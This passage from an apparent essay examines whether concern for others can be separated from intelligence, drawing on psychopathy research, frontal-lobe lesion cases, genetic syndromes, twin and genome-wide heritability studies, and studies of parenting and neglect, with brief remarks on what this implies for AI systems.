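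*Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* found that students high in primary psychopathy, which roughly corresponds to Factor 1, were less likely to reject harming someone in a dilemma. In students high in secondary psychopathy, the impulsive kind, weaker concern about causing harm was associated with difficulty identifying their own feelings. Answers to imaginary dilemmas are little evidence of how well the students run their own lives, but the results suggest that people can come to discount harm in more than one way.

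Many people who plan terribly are kind, which is a simpler problem for Maibom's explanation. Most of us know someone who forgets the rent and quits jobs on a whim but would give his last $20 to a friend in trouble. So poor practical reasoning isn't enough to make a person callous. A rationalist could answer that callousness comes from a more specific fault in reasoning, but would then have to say what that fault is without just describing a lack of concern.

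Zavaliy (2012) makes a similar objection in *On Rational Amoralists*, arguing that calling amoral people irrational is either factually false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what you want, some callous people aren't irrational, since they get what they want for decades. If it means failing to respond to other people's interests, every callous person is irrational by definition, so calling them irrational explains nothing.

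Coates (2017) argues in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy* that rationalists should rely less on faults in psychopaths' reasoning and accept that feelings are part of responding to reasons. On this view, a person without those feelings would be less than fully rational, however well he calculated. This may well save rationalism as a theory of morality, but rationalists who accept it can no longer expect intelligence alone to make a mind kind. A machine could be very good at prediction and planning and still lack the feelings that Coates thinks full rationality involves.

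### If judgment is intact, and if it isn't

If callous people's moral judgment is intact, then moral knowledge is much easier to acquire than kindness. Anyone of ordinary ability who grows up around praise and blame can learn what counts as wrong, even if they don't much mind doing it. A good score on a test of moral reasoning would then be weak evidence that a person or an AI system is kind, since either might call an act harmful and do it anyway.

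Psychopathic people have feelings, though perhaps weaker ones, and they learned moral rules from parents and teachers whose feelings shaped those rules. So even if their moral judgment is normal, that wouldn't show that a mind could learn morality without any feelings.

If their judgment is partly impaired, the lack of concern itself may be the cause, as the results on harm suggest. A mind without concern would then misjudge how bad some things are, and careful questions about degrees of wrongness might reveal the lack of concern. But a more intelligent mind would be better at working out the answers people wanted to hear.

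If the cause is instead a general weakness in practical reason, callous people are poor evidence that a highly capable mind could lack concern, because a machine that planned well would not share their weakness. But this is reassuring only if better planning makes people care more about others. A callous person who became more patient might only become better at choosing when to rob someone.

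## Can brain injury or a genetic condition remove one and leave the other?

Brain injury can take away much of a person's feeling for others without lowering their IQ, and some genetic conditions lower IQ without making people less warm. But the injured patients usually also lose the ability to manage their own lives, so they are weak examples of the capable but callous person the argument depends on.

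Brain injuries let researchers compare a person before and after. The family of a man with a brain tumor, for example, can describe what he was like the year before. Studies of psychopathy can't make this comparison, because nobody knows what a psychopathic man would have been like without his psychopathy.

### Why cases in both directions matter

Bell and Halligan (2009) give prosopagnosia as a simple example of a dissociation. People with the condition can't consciously recognize faces, but some still have a bodily form of recognition, in which their skin responds differently to famous faces.

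If a brain injury removes kindness but spares reasoning, that might mean only that kindness fails first as the brain loses capacity. If kindness needs 80% of the brain's normal capacity and reasoning needs only 60%, an injury that leaves 70% will remove kindness and spare reasoning. A general loss of capacity could not do the opposite, so a second patient who reasons badly but cares about people as much as ever would rule this explanation out.

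When an injury damages one part of the brain, the person's genes and upbringing stay the same, so the change that follows is better evidence of what that part does than a correlation across people is. A correlation can't show the effect of a part that works normally in everyone tested, and a healthy childhood could make two traits correlate even if they depend on different parts.

### A man who knew but didn't feel

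In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR. He was a successful 35-year-old accountant, married with two children, when his personality began to change. A tumor the size of a small orange was pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged, which included much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

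EVR could no longer keep a job. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. He divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, driving to each one to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

None of this showed in his test scores. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, report that two years after surgery he had a verbal IQ of 120, a nonverbal IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140 (the average for each is 100). *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of research on patients who test well but cope badly, puts his IQ above 130. All these scores date from after the operation, so his career is the main evidence of his earlier intelligence.

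In *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of his book *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes five tests of social and moral understanding given to a patient he calls Elliot. In one, Elliot had to think of ways to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flowerpot. In another, he had to say what might happen after a bank teller hands someone too much money. He did at least as well as the comparison group on both. In a third, he had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and his reasons ranked between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning. About 11% of middle-class American men reach the fifth stage by age 36.

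His emotions had changed. Damasio sums up the condition as "to know but not to feel". After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, the patient said that subjects like these had once moved him strongly but no longer did.

Elliot's case is good evidence that moral knowledge can survive the loss of the feelings that usually go with it, but it is weaker evidence about kindness. According to Loring and Meador, his manners and temper remained appropriate. His loss of feeling also extended to his own life, so it wasn't a loss of concern for other people in particular. He was just as calm about his own ruin, including his bankruptcy, and Damasio thought he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it.

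He also wasn't intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Although he could describe a sensible way to make friends or settle a dispute at work, he couldn't plan the next few hours of his own day.

### Damage in the first months of life

In 1999, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa reported on two young adults who had suffered brain injuries in infancy. A vehicle had run over one of them, a 20-year-old woman, when she was 15 months old. The other, a 23-year-old man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumor. Both scored normally on verbal reasoning, memory and arithmetic. They had grown up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

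The woman stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and abused people verbally and physically. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man threatened people, sometimes assaulted them, and did nothing for his child. Neither expressed any guilt.

Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. They approached dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. EVR had learned how to treat people in the three decades before his tumor and could still recall it when asked, but these two seem never to have learned it. The Iowa group had also studied more than 25 people who had similar injuries as adults. Those patients generally did not steal or attack anyone, and were more likely to harm themselves than others.

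The infant cases are the most striking evidence of separability from brain injury. Neither patient developed concern for others, despite ordinary intelligence, devoted parents and some twenty years of instruction. By comparison, children who lose the entire left cortex at a similar age seem to have milder language problems. The researchers suggest that the two patients' injuries may have disrupted learning from reward and punishment. If so, a scolding or a playmate's tears would have taught them very little, much as in Blair's account of psychopathy.

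But the same fault ruined their own lives. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, both kept choosing the decks with large wins and even larger losses. The man ran up heavy debts, and neither could make realistic plans. Their offenses were impulsive and so transparent that the researchers called them almost childlike, which makes the two very different from skilled manipulators.

Two cases are also very few, and neurologists are more likely to hear about a child with a frontal injury who steals than about one who grows up considerate. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes another case, subject to the same selection bias, of a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric problems whose left ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been malformed from birth.

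Some patients with frontal damage do well. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a patient with right frontal lobe damage who had no reported family or social problems over nine years. Loring and Meador describe K.M., who fractured his skull at 16 and became violent and destructive. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of K.M.'s frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterward K.M. was pleasant and considerate, and his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though he took a different form of the test. The diseased tissue had apparently been disrupting the healthy tissue around it. A personality change after an injury therefore doesn't show that concern was located in the damaged area.

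### Do patients care less about others, or about everything?

Experiments that compare groups of patients measure kindness more directly. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give an anonymous stranger. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, report that people with ventromedial damage gave less than others. In another experiment, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then proposed how to split some money. Healthy participants offered more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients did not.

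These results come close to showing a loss of kindness, since generosity requires giving something up, but the same damage also affects choices that involve nobody else. Patients keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it, and they are slow to adjust when a choice stops being rewarded. Messimeris and colleagues favor the idea that the ventromedial cortex values every kind of outcome on one common scale, including money for oneself and benefits to others. On that view, one injury can make a person both ungenerous and imprudent.

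Even so, prudence and kindness may not always fail together. Other brain regions appear to send the ventromedial cortex information about other people's interests, so a fault in that process could in principle reduce concern for others and leave prudence intact. The lesion studies can't settle this, because most involve about ten patients or fewer, usually with damage on only one side. Their results also conflict. In one study, patients with ventromedial damage cooperated more than other people in a game about contributing to a shared pot.

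These patients may also differ from people with psychopathy in how their empathy fails. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, showed 13 patients pictures of child refugees. Before each picture, the patients chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. They chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. Unlike the psychopathic people in Keysers and Gazzola's account, these patients seem willing to try to empathize, but earlier research suggests that people with such damage do so poorly.

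The experiment could detect only a fairly large difference, and choosing to think about a refugee's feelings is much easier than helping one. The same researchers also found no reluctance to empathize in people with damage to the amygdala. If the desire to empathize depended on the amygdala, those patients should have avoided empathizing. But Blair's theory is about learning from distress, which the task didn't test.

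### Dementia and scattered injuries

Behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, often when people are in their fifties or sixties. Memory is relatively well preserved at first, but a previously affectionate husband may shrug when his wife breaks her wrist. Early loss of sympathy or empathy is one of six features doctors use to diagnose the disease. When an international group tested the current criteria in 2011 on patients whose disease had been confirmed at autopsy, roughly three-quarters had this feature.

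Many of these patients also begin to break the law. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) reviewed the medical records of a large memory clinic and found criminal behavior in 37% of 171 people with the disease, compared with 8% of 545 people with Alzheimer's. Much of it was minor, such as shoplifting, traffic offenses and urinating in public. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) interviewed patients with frontotemporal dementia who had done such things. The patients knew that their behavior was wrong and claimed to feel remorse, but showed no concern about the consequences.

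Alzheimer's disease is a rough contrast, because it usually damages memory first and often leaves warmth in place for years. Virginia Sturm and colleagues (2013) found that people with Alzheimer's caught other people's emotions more readily than healthy people did. Catching an emotion is not kindness, but Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia together come close to a double dissociation between memory and sympathy. They don't separate planning from sympathy, because frontotemporal dementia also damages judgment.

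Injuries to different parts of the brain can lead to similar behavior. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists cases of antisocial personality change after damage to several regions outside the ventromedial cortex, including the hypothalamus and the front of the temporal lobes. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) looked for what such injuries have in common in 17 cases where criminal behavior began after a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in all of them. The researchers then used scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each damaged area. All 17 areas were connected to the same network, and a second set of 23 cases gave similar results.

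That network includes regions associated with moral judgment, the value of outcomes and understanding other minds. It does not include the regions most associated with self-control or empathy. So the patients may have turned to crime because other people's interests counted for less in their decisions, even if they could still feel for others. But crime is only weak evidence of unkindness, and because the researchers selected patients who had committed crimes, their findings don't show how many people with the same injuries stay law-abiding.

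### Williams syndrome and Down syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are missing one of their two copies of about 26 neighboring genes on chromosome 7. Their average IQ in published samples is usually between about 50 and 70. They have particular trouble with drawing and puzzles, and do better with language. They are also unusually sociable. Many children with the syndrome walk up to strangers, look closely at their faces and start talking, and parents tend to rate them as highly empathetic.

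Responses to distress are better evidence of kindness than friendliness alone. A boy who hugs the mail carrier may just enjoy hugs, or may lack the wariness that holds other children back. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000) describe an experiment in which the experimenter pretended to hurt her knee. Children with Williams syndrome showed more sympathy than children with Prader-Willi syndrome, another genetic condition that lowers IQ.

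The sympathy of people with Williams syndrome doesn't always help them work out what someone else wants. Deborah Fidler and colleagues (2007) had an experimenter act as if she loved one food and hated another. Young children with the syndrome reacted more to her emotions than other children with developmental disabilities did, but were no better at using those emotions to decide which food to give her. They seem to have plenty of affective empathy and some real concern, but weaker cognitive empathy. People with this combination can be kind, but will sometimes need help knowing how.

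Down syndrome may be an even better example. Connie Kasari and colleagues (2003) found that when an experimenter seemed to be hurt, children with Down syndrome offered more comfort than other children did. Yet they were less likely to say they shared the feelings of characters in stories. Comforting someone takes a little effort, so it is closer to kindness than sociability or shared emotion is.

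These conditions complete a double dissociation between IQ and concern for others, since people with a low IQ can still care about others, and people whose feeling for others has faded can still have a high IQ. So concern isn't just the first thing to fail whenever a brain is under strain. But the injuries and genetic conditions don't show the same double dissociation for planning. People who plan badly can be kind, but none of the injuries described here produced someone who planned well and didn't care. Premise 1 depends on that second kind of person, so the case that they exist still rests on psychopathy and ordinary experience.

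### Autism and people who give away a kidney

Psychologists have often described autism as the reverse of psychopathy, with weak cognitive empathy and intact affective empathy. Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) found roughly this pattern in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but said they cared less about people they had hurt. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but cared as much as other boys did.

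The simple version of this contrast has not held up well. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured brain responses to the pain of a loved one. People who had more difficulty identifying their own feelings had weaker responses. That difficulty is common in autism but not part of it, and autism itself made no further difference. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, because non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. Song and colleagues found that people with psychopathic traits are also somewhat worse at working out what others think. Even a perfect contrast would only separate two kinds of empathy from each other, and many autistic people are highly intelligent.

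People who donate a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. The psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned 19 of these donors and 20 other people. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala that responded more strongly to frightened faces, the opposite of what Blair's account predicts for psychopathy. But the groups were small, and scans of psychopathic people have given inconsistent results for the same region.

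A later experiment from Marsh's laboratory, led by Kruti Vekaria (2017), is more convincing because it measured what people would give up. Participants chose whether to keep a sum of money or share it with someone else, ranging from a close friend to a near stranger. Most people become much less generous as the other person becomes more distant, but the donors' generosity fell far less. This suggests that the weight people give to others' welfare varies by degree at the kind end of the range as well as the callous end. However, the donors had already decided to donate when they took part, so some may have been more generous to live up to that decision.

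### Parts that separate may have grown together

Even a clear double dissociation would not show that kindness and intelligence had separate origins. David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) illustrates why with an artificial neural network that had learned to read words through their meanings. When he damaged one set of connections, the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. Severe damage to another set had the opposite effect, even though both sets had developed in a single course of training on a single task.

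EVR's case is compatible with concern and intelligence sharing an origin of this kind, since he had 35 years to learn before his personality changed.

The two patients injured in infancy are better evidence about where kindness comes from, because the damage came before most of their learning. Their general intelligence did not make up for whatever they had lost. But they needed what they had lost to learn to look after themselves as well as to care about others, so their cases don't show whether a child who could learn prudence would also learn kindness.

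## How much of the difference between people is inherited, and how much can upbringing change?

Genetic differences account for roughly half of the variation between people in emotional empathy, and usually somewhat more than half of the variation between children in callousness. Upbringing matters too, at least early in life. But most studies of upbringing measure how children behave, which is only indirect evidence of how much they care.

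For the argument that kindness is separable from intelligence, the size of these figures matters less than whether the same genes affect both traits. If mostly different genes affect them, the traits have at least partly different causes. A weak correlation between test scores isn't enough to show this.

### How researchers use twins to measure heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

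In a large hypothetical twin study, scores on an empathy questionnaire correlate at .50 for identical twins and .26 for fraternal twins. Let A be the genetic share of the differences between people and C the share due to growing up in the same family. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, so A + C = .50. Fraternal twins have all of C but only half of A in common, so A/2 + C = .26. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A/2 = .24, so A, the heritability, is .48 and C is .02. The remaining .50 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as a serious illness, a good friend or a mistake in filling in the questionnaire.

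The method assumes that families don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect empathy. If more similar treatment raised the identical twins' correlation by .05, the formula would double that error and overstate heritability by .10. Mothers who think of their identical twins as a matching pair could cause the same problem by rating them as more alike than they are.

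### Emotional and cognitive empathy

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of twin studies and found that genes accounted for 48.3% of the differences between people in emotional empathy and 26.9% in cognitive empathy. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On performance tests of cognitive empathy, the shared family environment accounted for 11.9% of the differences, possibly because some families talk about feelings more than others.

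The different heritabilities of the two kinds of empathy don't show that they have different causes. Two traits can depend on the same genes and still have different heritabilities because one is harder to measure. Measurement error makes identical twins' scores differ, so a noisier test makes a trait look less heritable. Equal heritabilities wouldn't show that two traits share causes either, since equally heritable traits can depend on entirely different genes.

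Tests of cognitive empathy can be very noisy. Warrier, Grasby and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of cognitive empathy*, gave a 14-question version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test to 749 Australian twins and estimated its heritability at 28%. When 259 participants in the Australian project retook the test almost two years later, their two scores correlated at .47. If 47% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, genes account for .28/.47, or about 60%, of those differences. This correction is rough, since some people may really have changed in two years, but it raises the heritability estimate for cognitive empathy to about the level of emotional empathy.

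Some tests show no sign of inherited differences. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested 344 seven-year-old twins in Israel on recognizing emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins. With only 59 identical pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest genetic effect.

### Do the same genes affect empathy and intelligence?

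Genome-wide studies offer a more direct test. Researchers compare people at millions of places where DNA commonly varies and look for variants that are slightly more frequent in people who score high on a trait. They can then calculate the genetic correlation between two traits, which measures how far the variants associated with one are also associated with the other. It is 1 if the genetic influences match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

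Warrier and colleagues estimated genetic correlations for the Eyes Test using data from 89,553 people, most of them customers of the genetics company 23andMe. Scores had a genetic correlation of .34 with years of education, .40 with attending college and .34 with childhood cognitive ability. Cognitive empathy, as this test measures it, therefore shares some of its genetic influences with intelligence. A correlation of .34 means that genetic differences in one trait statistically account for about 12% of those in the other.

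A year later, much the same team published *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018). The study used the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire that covers both understanding other people's feelings and responding to them. Among 46,861 customers of 23andMe, empathy had no significant genetic correlation with years of education, which the researchers treated as a stand-in for IQ. Its genetic correlation with the Eyes Test was only .18.

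The two studies are some of the best evidence that empathy and intelligence have partly different causes. The genes that help people read faces overlap with those that help them at school, but the genes that lead people to describe themselves as empathetic apparently don't. If empathy and intelligence had a common source that varied genetically, the studies should have found variants that raised or lowered both.

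However, the Empathy Quotient had a genetic correlation of .45 with extraversion, so it may partly measure how much people enjoy company. A sociable person with little concern for others could score well. Years of education depend on persistence and family money as well as intelligence. A nonsignificant result is also compatible with a small overlap, though one as large as the Eyes Test's .34 would have been hard to miss.

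Some psychologists doubt that the Eyes Test measures any social ability. Its answers include some difficult words, which gives people with large vocabularies an advantage, and this could explain part of the overlap with education.

Genetic correlations, like correlations between scores, can't reveal a shared cause that hardly varies between people, such as an ability to learn that almost everyone inherits.

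Neither study identified a "gene for empathy". In the study of self-reported empathy, no single variant passed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made stricter than usual because they also analyzed men and women separately. The leading variants each accounted for less than 0.02% of the differences between people after a correction for chance. All the common variants together accounted for 11%. Neuroscience News' *Genes Play a Role in Empathy* quotes Warrier as saying that only a tenth of individual differences in empathy are due to genetics. That is misleading, because the method counts only the additive effects of common variants. Twin studies, which also capture the effects of rare variants and combinations of genes, put heritability at about a third.

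### Callous children

The largest twin studies of callousness come from the Twins Early Development Study, which has followed thousands of pairs born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. For *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and her colleagues asked teachers to rate 3,687 pairs for callous-unemotional traits and antisocial behavior. The researchers then examined how closely the most callous children, roughly the top tenth, resembled their twins.

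*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, a later paper that tabulates the results, gives a heritability of 67% for being this callous. Antisocial behavior was 81% heritable in children who were also very callous, but only 30% heritable in those who weren't. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, running from 50% to above 100% for the first group and from below zero to 70% for the second, so this famous contrast is only tentative evidence that callous children misbehave for different reasons from other children.

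In the same table, Larsson and colleagues found that callousness was 80% heritable among children in the twin study who were very callous but not especially antisocial. This result bears more directly on the argument because these children are closer to the callous but self-controlled person of premise 1 than most prisoners are. If callousness came only from general trouble with self-control, it would be strange for it to be so strongly inherited in children who behave reasonably well.

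Most other studies have given somewhat lower figures. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, cite a review by Moore and colleagues that reported heritability of 36% to 67% in middle childhood and adolescence. They also analyzed two samples of their own, one of them from poorer neighborhoods in Michigan. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, averaged teachers' ratings of British twins at ages 7, 9 and 12. The formula from the worked example gives results very close to those of the researchers' more elaborate models.

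| Sample | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Heritability by the formula | Heritability in the researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, ages 6–11, mothers' ratings (Tomlinson and colleagues) | .46 | .20 | .52 | .51 |
| Britain, age 7, parents' ratings (Tomlinson and colleagues) | .65 | .37 | .56 | .59 |
| Britain, ages 7–12, teachers' ratings (Viding and colleagues) | .63 | .31 | .64 | .64 |

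The shared family environment accounted for almost none of the differences in any of these samples, and at most 7% in the researchers' models.

Viding and colleagues also estimated heritability directly from DNA, by testing whether unrelated children who were slightly more similar genetically were also more similar in callousness. This gave an estimate of 7%, compared with 64% from twins. For intelligence in the same group of children, the DNA estimate was 35% and the twin estimate was 46%. Perhaps callousness depends more than intelligence does on rare variants, which the DNA method misses, and that would be another sign that the two traits have different causes.

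But the 7% estimate comes from only 2,930 children and has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The researchers write that the true figure is probably below 20%, though a conventional 95% interval would reach about 31%. If the estimate for intelligence is equally uncertain, the gap between 7% and 35% could easily be due to chance. Twin studies may also overestimate the heritability of callousness, for instance because teachers mix up identical twins, but Viding and colleagues think other evidence supports the twin figures.

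### More than one way to become callous

Psychologists have long suspected that some children are callous by temperament and others become callous in response to abuse or neglect. Children in the second group tend to be more anxious. If this is right, genes should contribute less to callousness in anxious children, and individual experience should contribute more.

Tomlinson and colleagues found some support for this. In both of their samples, experiences that twins did not share made more difference to callousness when children were more anxious. In the British sample of 13,486 children, genes also made less difference when children were more anxious. This genetic result reversed in one version of the statistical model, and an earlier study of the most callous children in the same project found no significant difference in the heritability of callousness between anxious children (66%) and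 calm ones (75%).

A calm child who has never minded other people's distress may have little or no capacity for concern, while an anxious child who has learned to stop minding may have started with ordinary concern and suppressed it. Only the first case would be much evidence that concern depends on something inborn. We can't learn how common each case is from studies that average the two groups together.

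The influence of genes also seems to depend on whether researchers measure how callous children are or how their callousness changes. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) followed 8,958 British twin pairs from age 7 to 16. Differences in how callous the children were at age 7 were 76.5% heritable, while differences in how they changed afterward were 43.6% heritable.

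Hung, Ganiban and Saudino (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, studied 310 twin pairs at ages 3, 4 and 5. Most children became less callous as they got older. Genes mostly explained why the same children tended to stay near the top or bottom of the ranking. But whether a child's callousness fell quickly, fell slowly or rose depended mainly on experiences that the child's twin did not share. Some of this apparent effect of experience may be measurement error, such as a parent filling in the form on a bad day, though random error is less likely to produce a steady trend.

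### What heritability leaves open

Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, so it can't show whether the kindness most people share is innate. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. The heritability of finger number is therefore low, even though genes guide the development of hands. Concern for others could likewise be inborn in almost everyone, with differences that come partly from experience. Or almost everyone might learn it from their families, with genes affecting only how quickly they learn. A heritability of 48% is equally consistent with both explanations.

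Genes can also affect children by changing how other people treat them. Suppose some babies smile early because of their genes, and adults respond by playing with them more and comforting them faster. If the extra attention teaches those babies to care about others, a twin study will count that concern as genetic, even though the babies learned it. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, report good evidence that children's inherited temperament affects how adults treat them, even when those adults are adoptive parents.

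A highly heritable trait can still be changed by the environment. Height was 80% heritable in the British twins, yet average height rose a great deal in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better and had fewer childhood diseases. A heritability estimate applies to the range of environments that people in the study had. If no one in the study had an unusually good upbringing, the study can't show what such an upbringing would do.

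For the same reason, parents may still matter even though the shared family effect is close to zero. Parents may treat two children differently, or the same treatment may affect them differently. If a warm home helps only children with a genetic risk of callousness, much of that benefit counts as heritability in the standard twin model. Researchers have to measure parenting directly to find these effects.

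### Can warm parenting offset an inherited risk?

Callous children tend to have harsher and less affectionate parents, but this could be because the parents pass on the relevant genes. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) found that parents with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had more callous teenagers and were also harsher and less warm. The correlation alone can't show whether these teenagers inherited their callousness or developed it in response to how their parents treated them.

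Adoption separates the effects of inheritance and upbringing, since one set of parents supplies the genes and another the home. Hyde, Waller and colleagues (2016), in *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors*, used an American study of 561 children adopted soon after birth. Children whose biological mothers had a history of more severe antisocial behavior tended to be more callous at 27 months, even though other people had raised them, so something inherited seems to matter.

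The researchers had also watched the adoptive parents try to get their children to put away some toys at 18 months old. Some parents offered a lot of praise and encouragement, and others very little. When the adoptive parent was very encouraging, the link between the biological mother's behavior and the child's callousness was weaker. In their later review, Hyde and colleagues make the stronger claim that positive parenting can "knock out" the genetic effect at this age.

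*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarizes a related analysis of the same families, which suggests how this might work. Biological mothers who were unusually fearless tended to have fearless toddlers, who then tended to become callous. Again, very positive parenting reduced the risk. This fits Blair's account of how children learn not to hurt people. A fearless child won't learn much from a scolding, but may still want to please someone who is nice to him.

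Some of what looks like genetic risk in this study might come from drug use or stress during pregnancy, because a biological mother also provides the environment before birth. The toddlers may also have influenced the parenting, because it is easier to praise a child who is putting the toys away. And callousness at 27 months means things like showing little guilt after misbehaving, which many two-year-olds grow out of, so the study doesn't show that a warm adoptive home prevents callousness in adults.

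Twin studies partly support the idea that parenting affects callousness. Hyde and colleagues describe one in which callousness in middle childhood was less heritable when parents were warm and involved and rarely harsh. Genes can't explain why identical twins differ, so researchers also compare identical twins whose parents treat them differently. In 2018, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that the twin who received harsher and less affectionate treatment tended to be more callous. Even here, the callousness might have come first. For example, a mother may hug one twin less because he squirms away.

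Other results give less support to the idea that parental warmth is what matters. I-Tzu Hung's dissertation, *Exploring the development of callous-unemotional behaviors in preschoolers* (2025), found that callousness was related to negative parenting but not to positive parenting, and that the link was environmental rather than genetic. In *Genetic versus environmental influences on callous–unemotional traits in preadolescence*, Perlstein, Hawes and colleagues (2022) studied 772 pairs of twins and found that individual experience had more influence on callousness in children who felt less accepted by their parents. But they found no genetic or environmental causes shared by acceptance and callousness.

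The conflict may be smaller than it appears. If warmth mainly helps children who have an inherited risk, studies that average over all children will detect little benefit. Harshness may be bad for nearly everyone, in which case the same studies would detect its effect more easily. The adoption study found a benefit of warmth in the children at risk, but I would want to see it in older children before relying on it.

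### What severe neglect does

Ordinary families differ too little to show what happens when a child gets almost no care. Romania's orphanages came close to that level of neglect under Nicolae Ceaușescu and for some years after his fall in 1989. Babies there often spent most of the day in their cots, while a few staff on changing shifts looked after a whole ward.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions either to good foster care or to the care they would otherwise have received. Random assignment makes genetic differences an unlikely explanation for later differences between the two groups. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12. Those who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than Romanian children who never had. Among the boys, those assigned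 to foster care were less callous than those who weren't. The researchers found no such benefit for girls.

The difference among the boys seemed to depend on how caregivers responded when a child was upset, not on how warm they were in general. You might expect this if children learn to care about others' distress partly by having someone care about theirs. But nobody randomly assigned that part of the caregivers' behavior, and results that appear in only one sex often fail to replicate.

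Neglect also harmed the children's intelligence. In an earlier report from the project, Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) found that the foster children had an average IQ of about 81 at four and a half, compared with 73 for those assigned to the usual care. Foster care therefore reduced callousness and raised intelligence, possibly through separate mechanisms, since neglect can damage two at once. This means that children normally get what they need for kindness and for intelligence from the same people, so it is hard to tell from ordinary families whether one could develop without the other.

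### Treating callous children

Some standard methods for improving children's behavior work less well for callous children. In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds followed boys aged 4 to 8 whose parents were learning to reward good behavior and use time-outs for bad behavior. The callous boys improved less than the others. They responded about as well to rewards but less well to time-outs, which seemed to bother them little. The psychopathic adults in Blair's experiment were similarly indifferent to the size of their losses.

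Therapists have since adapted these programs for callous children. One is parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist watches a parent and child play and coaches the parent through an earpiece. The adapted version emphasizes affection and rewards more, relies less on punishment, and teaches children to recognize and respond to emotions. Eva Kimonis and colleagues (2019) tried it with 23 families and reported fewer conduct problems, less callousness and more empathy. The study had no comparison group, so some of the children might have improved anyway, as most of the preschoolers in Hung's study did.

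Tomlinson and colleagues sum up the wider research by saying that callous children benefit from standard treatment but don't usually reach the normal range. This is partly because they start with more severe problems. Suppose a score above 15 on a scale of conduct problems is cause for concern. If one boy goes from 20 to 12 and a more callous boy goes from 30 to 22, both have improved by 8 points, but only the first is now in the normal range.

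In a trial of adapted parent training, anxious callous children improved faster than calm ones but lost their gains sooner once treatment ended. If callousness were mainly a habit of attention, we might expect a new habit to last. The gains may have faded because these children had a reason to behave better only while their parents kept up the new routine, or because the stress that made them anxious had never gone away.

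### Is psychopathy untreatable?

The results of one program in Ontario contributed a lot to the belief that psychopathy can't be treated. In the late 1960s and 1970s, a maximum-security hospital put patients in charge of much of one another's therapy. This included long encounter groups, sometimes held naked, and in some cases LSD. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier (1992) compared men who had been through the program with similar men who had gone to prison. Among those with high psychopathy scores, 77% of the treated men later committed violent offenses, compared with 55% of the untreated men. Treatment seemed to help the men with lower scores.

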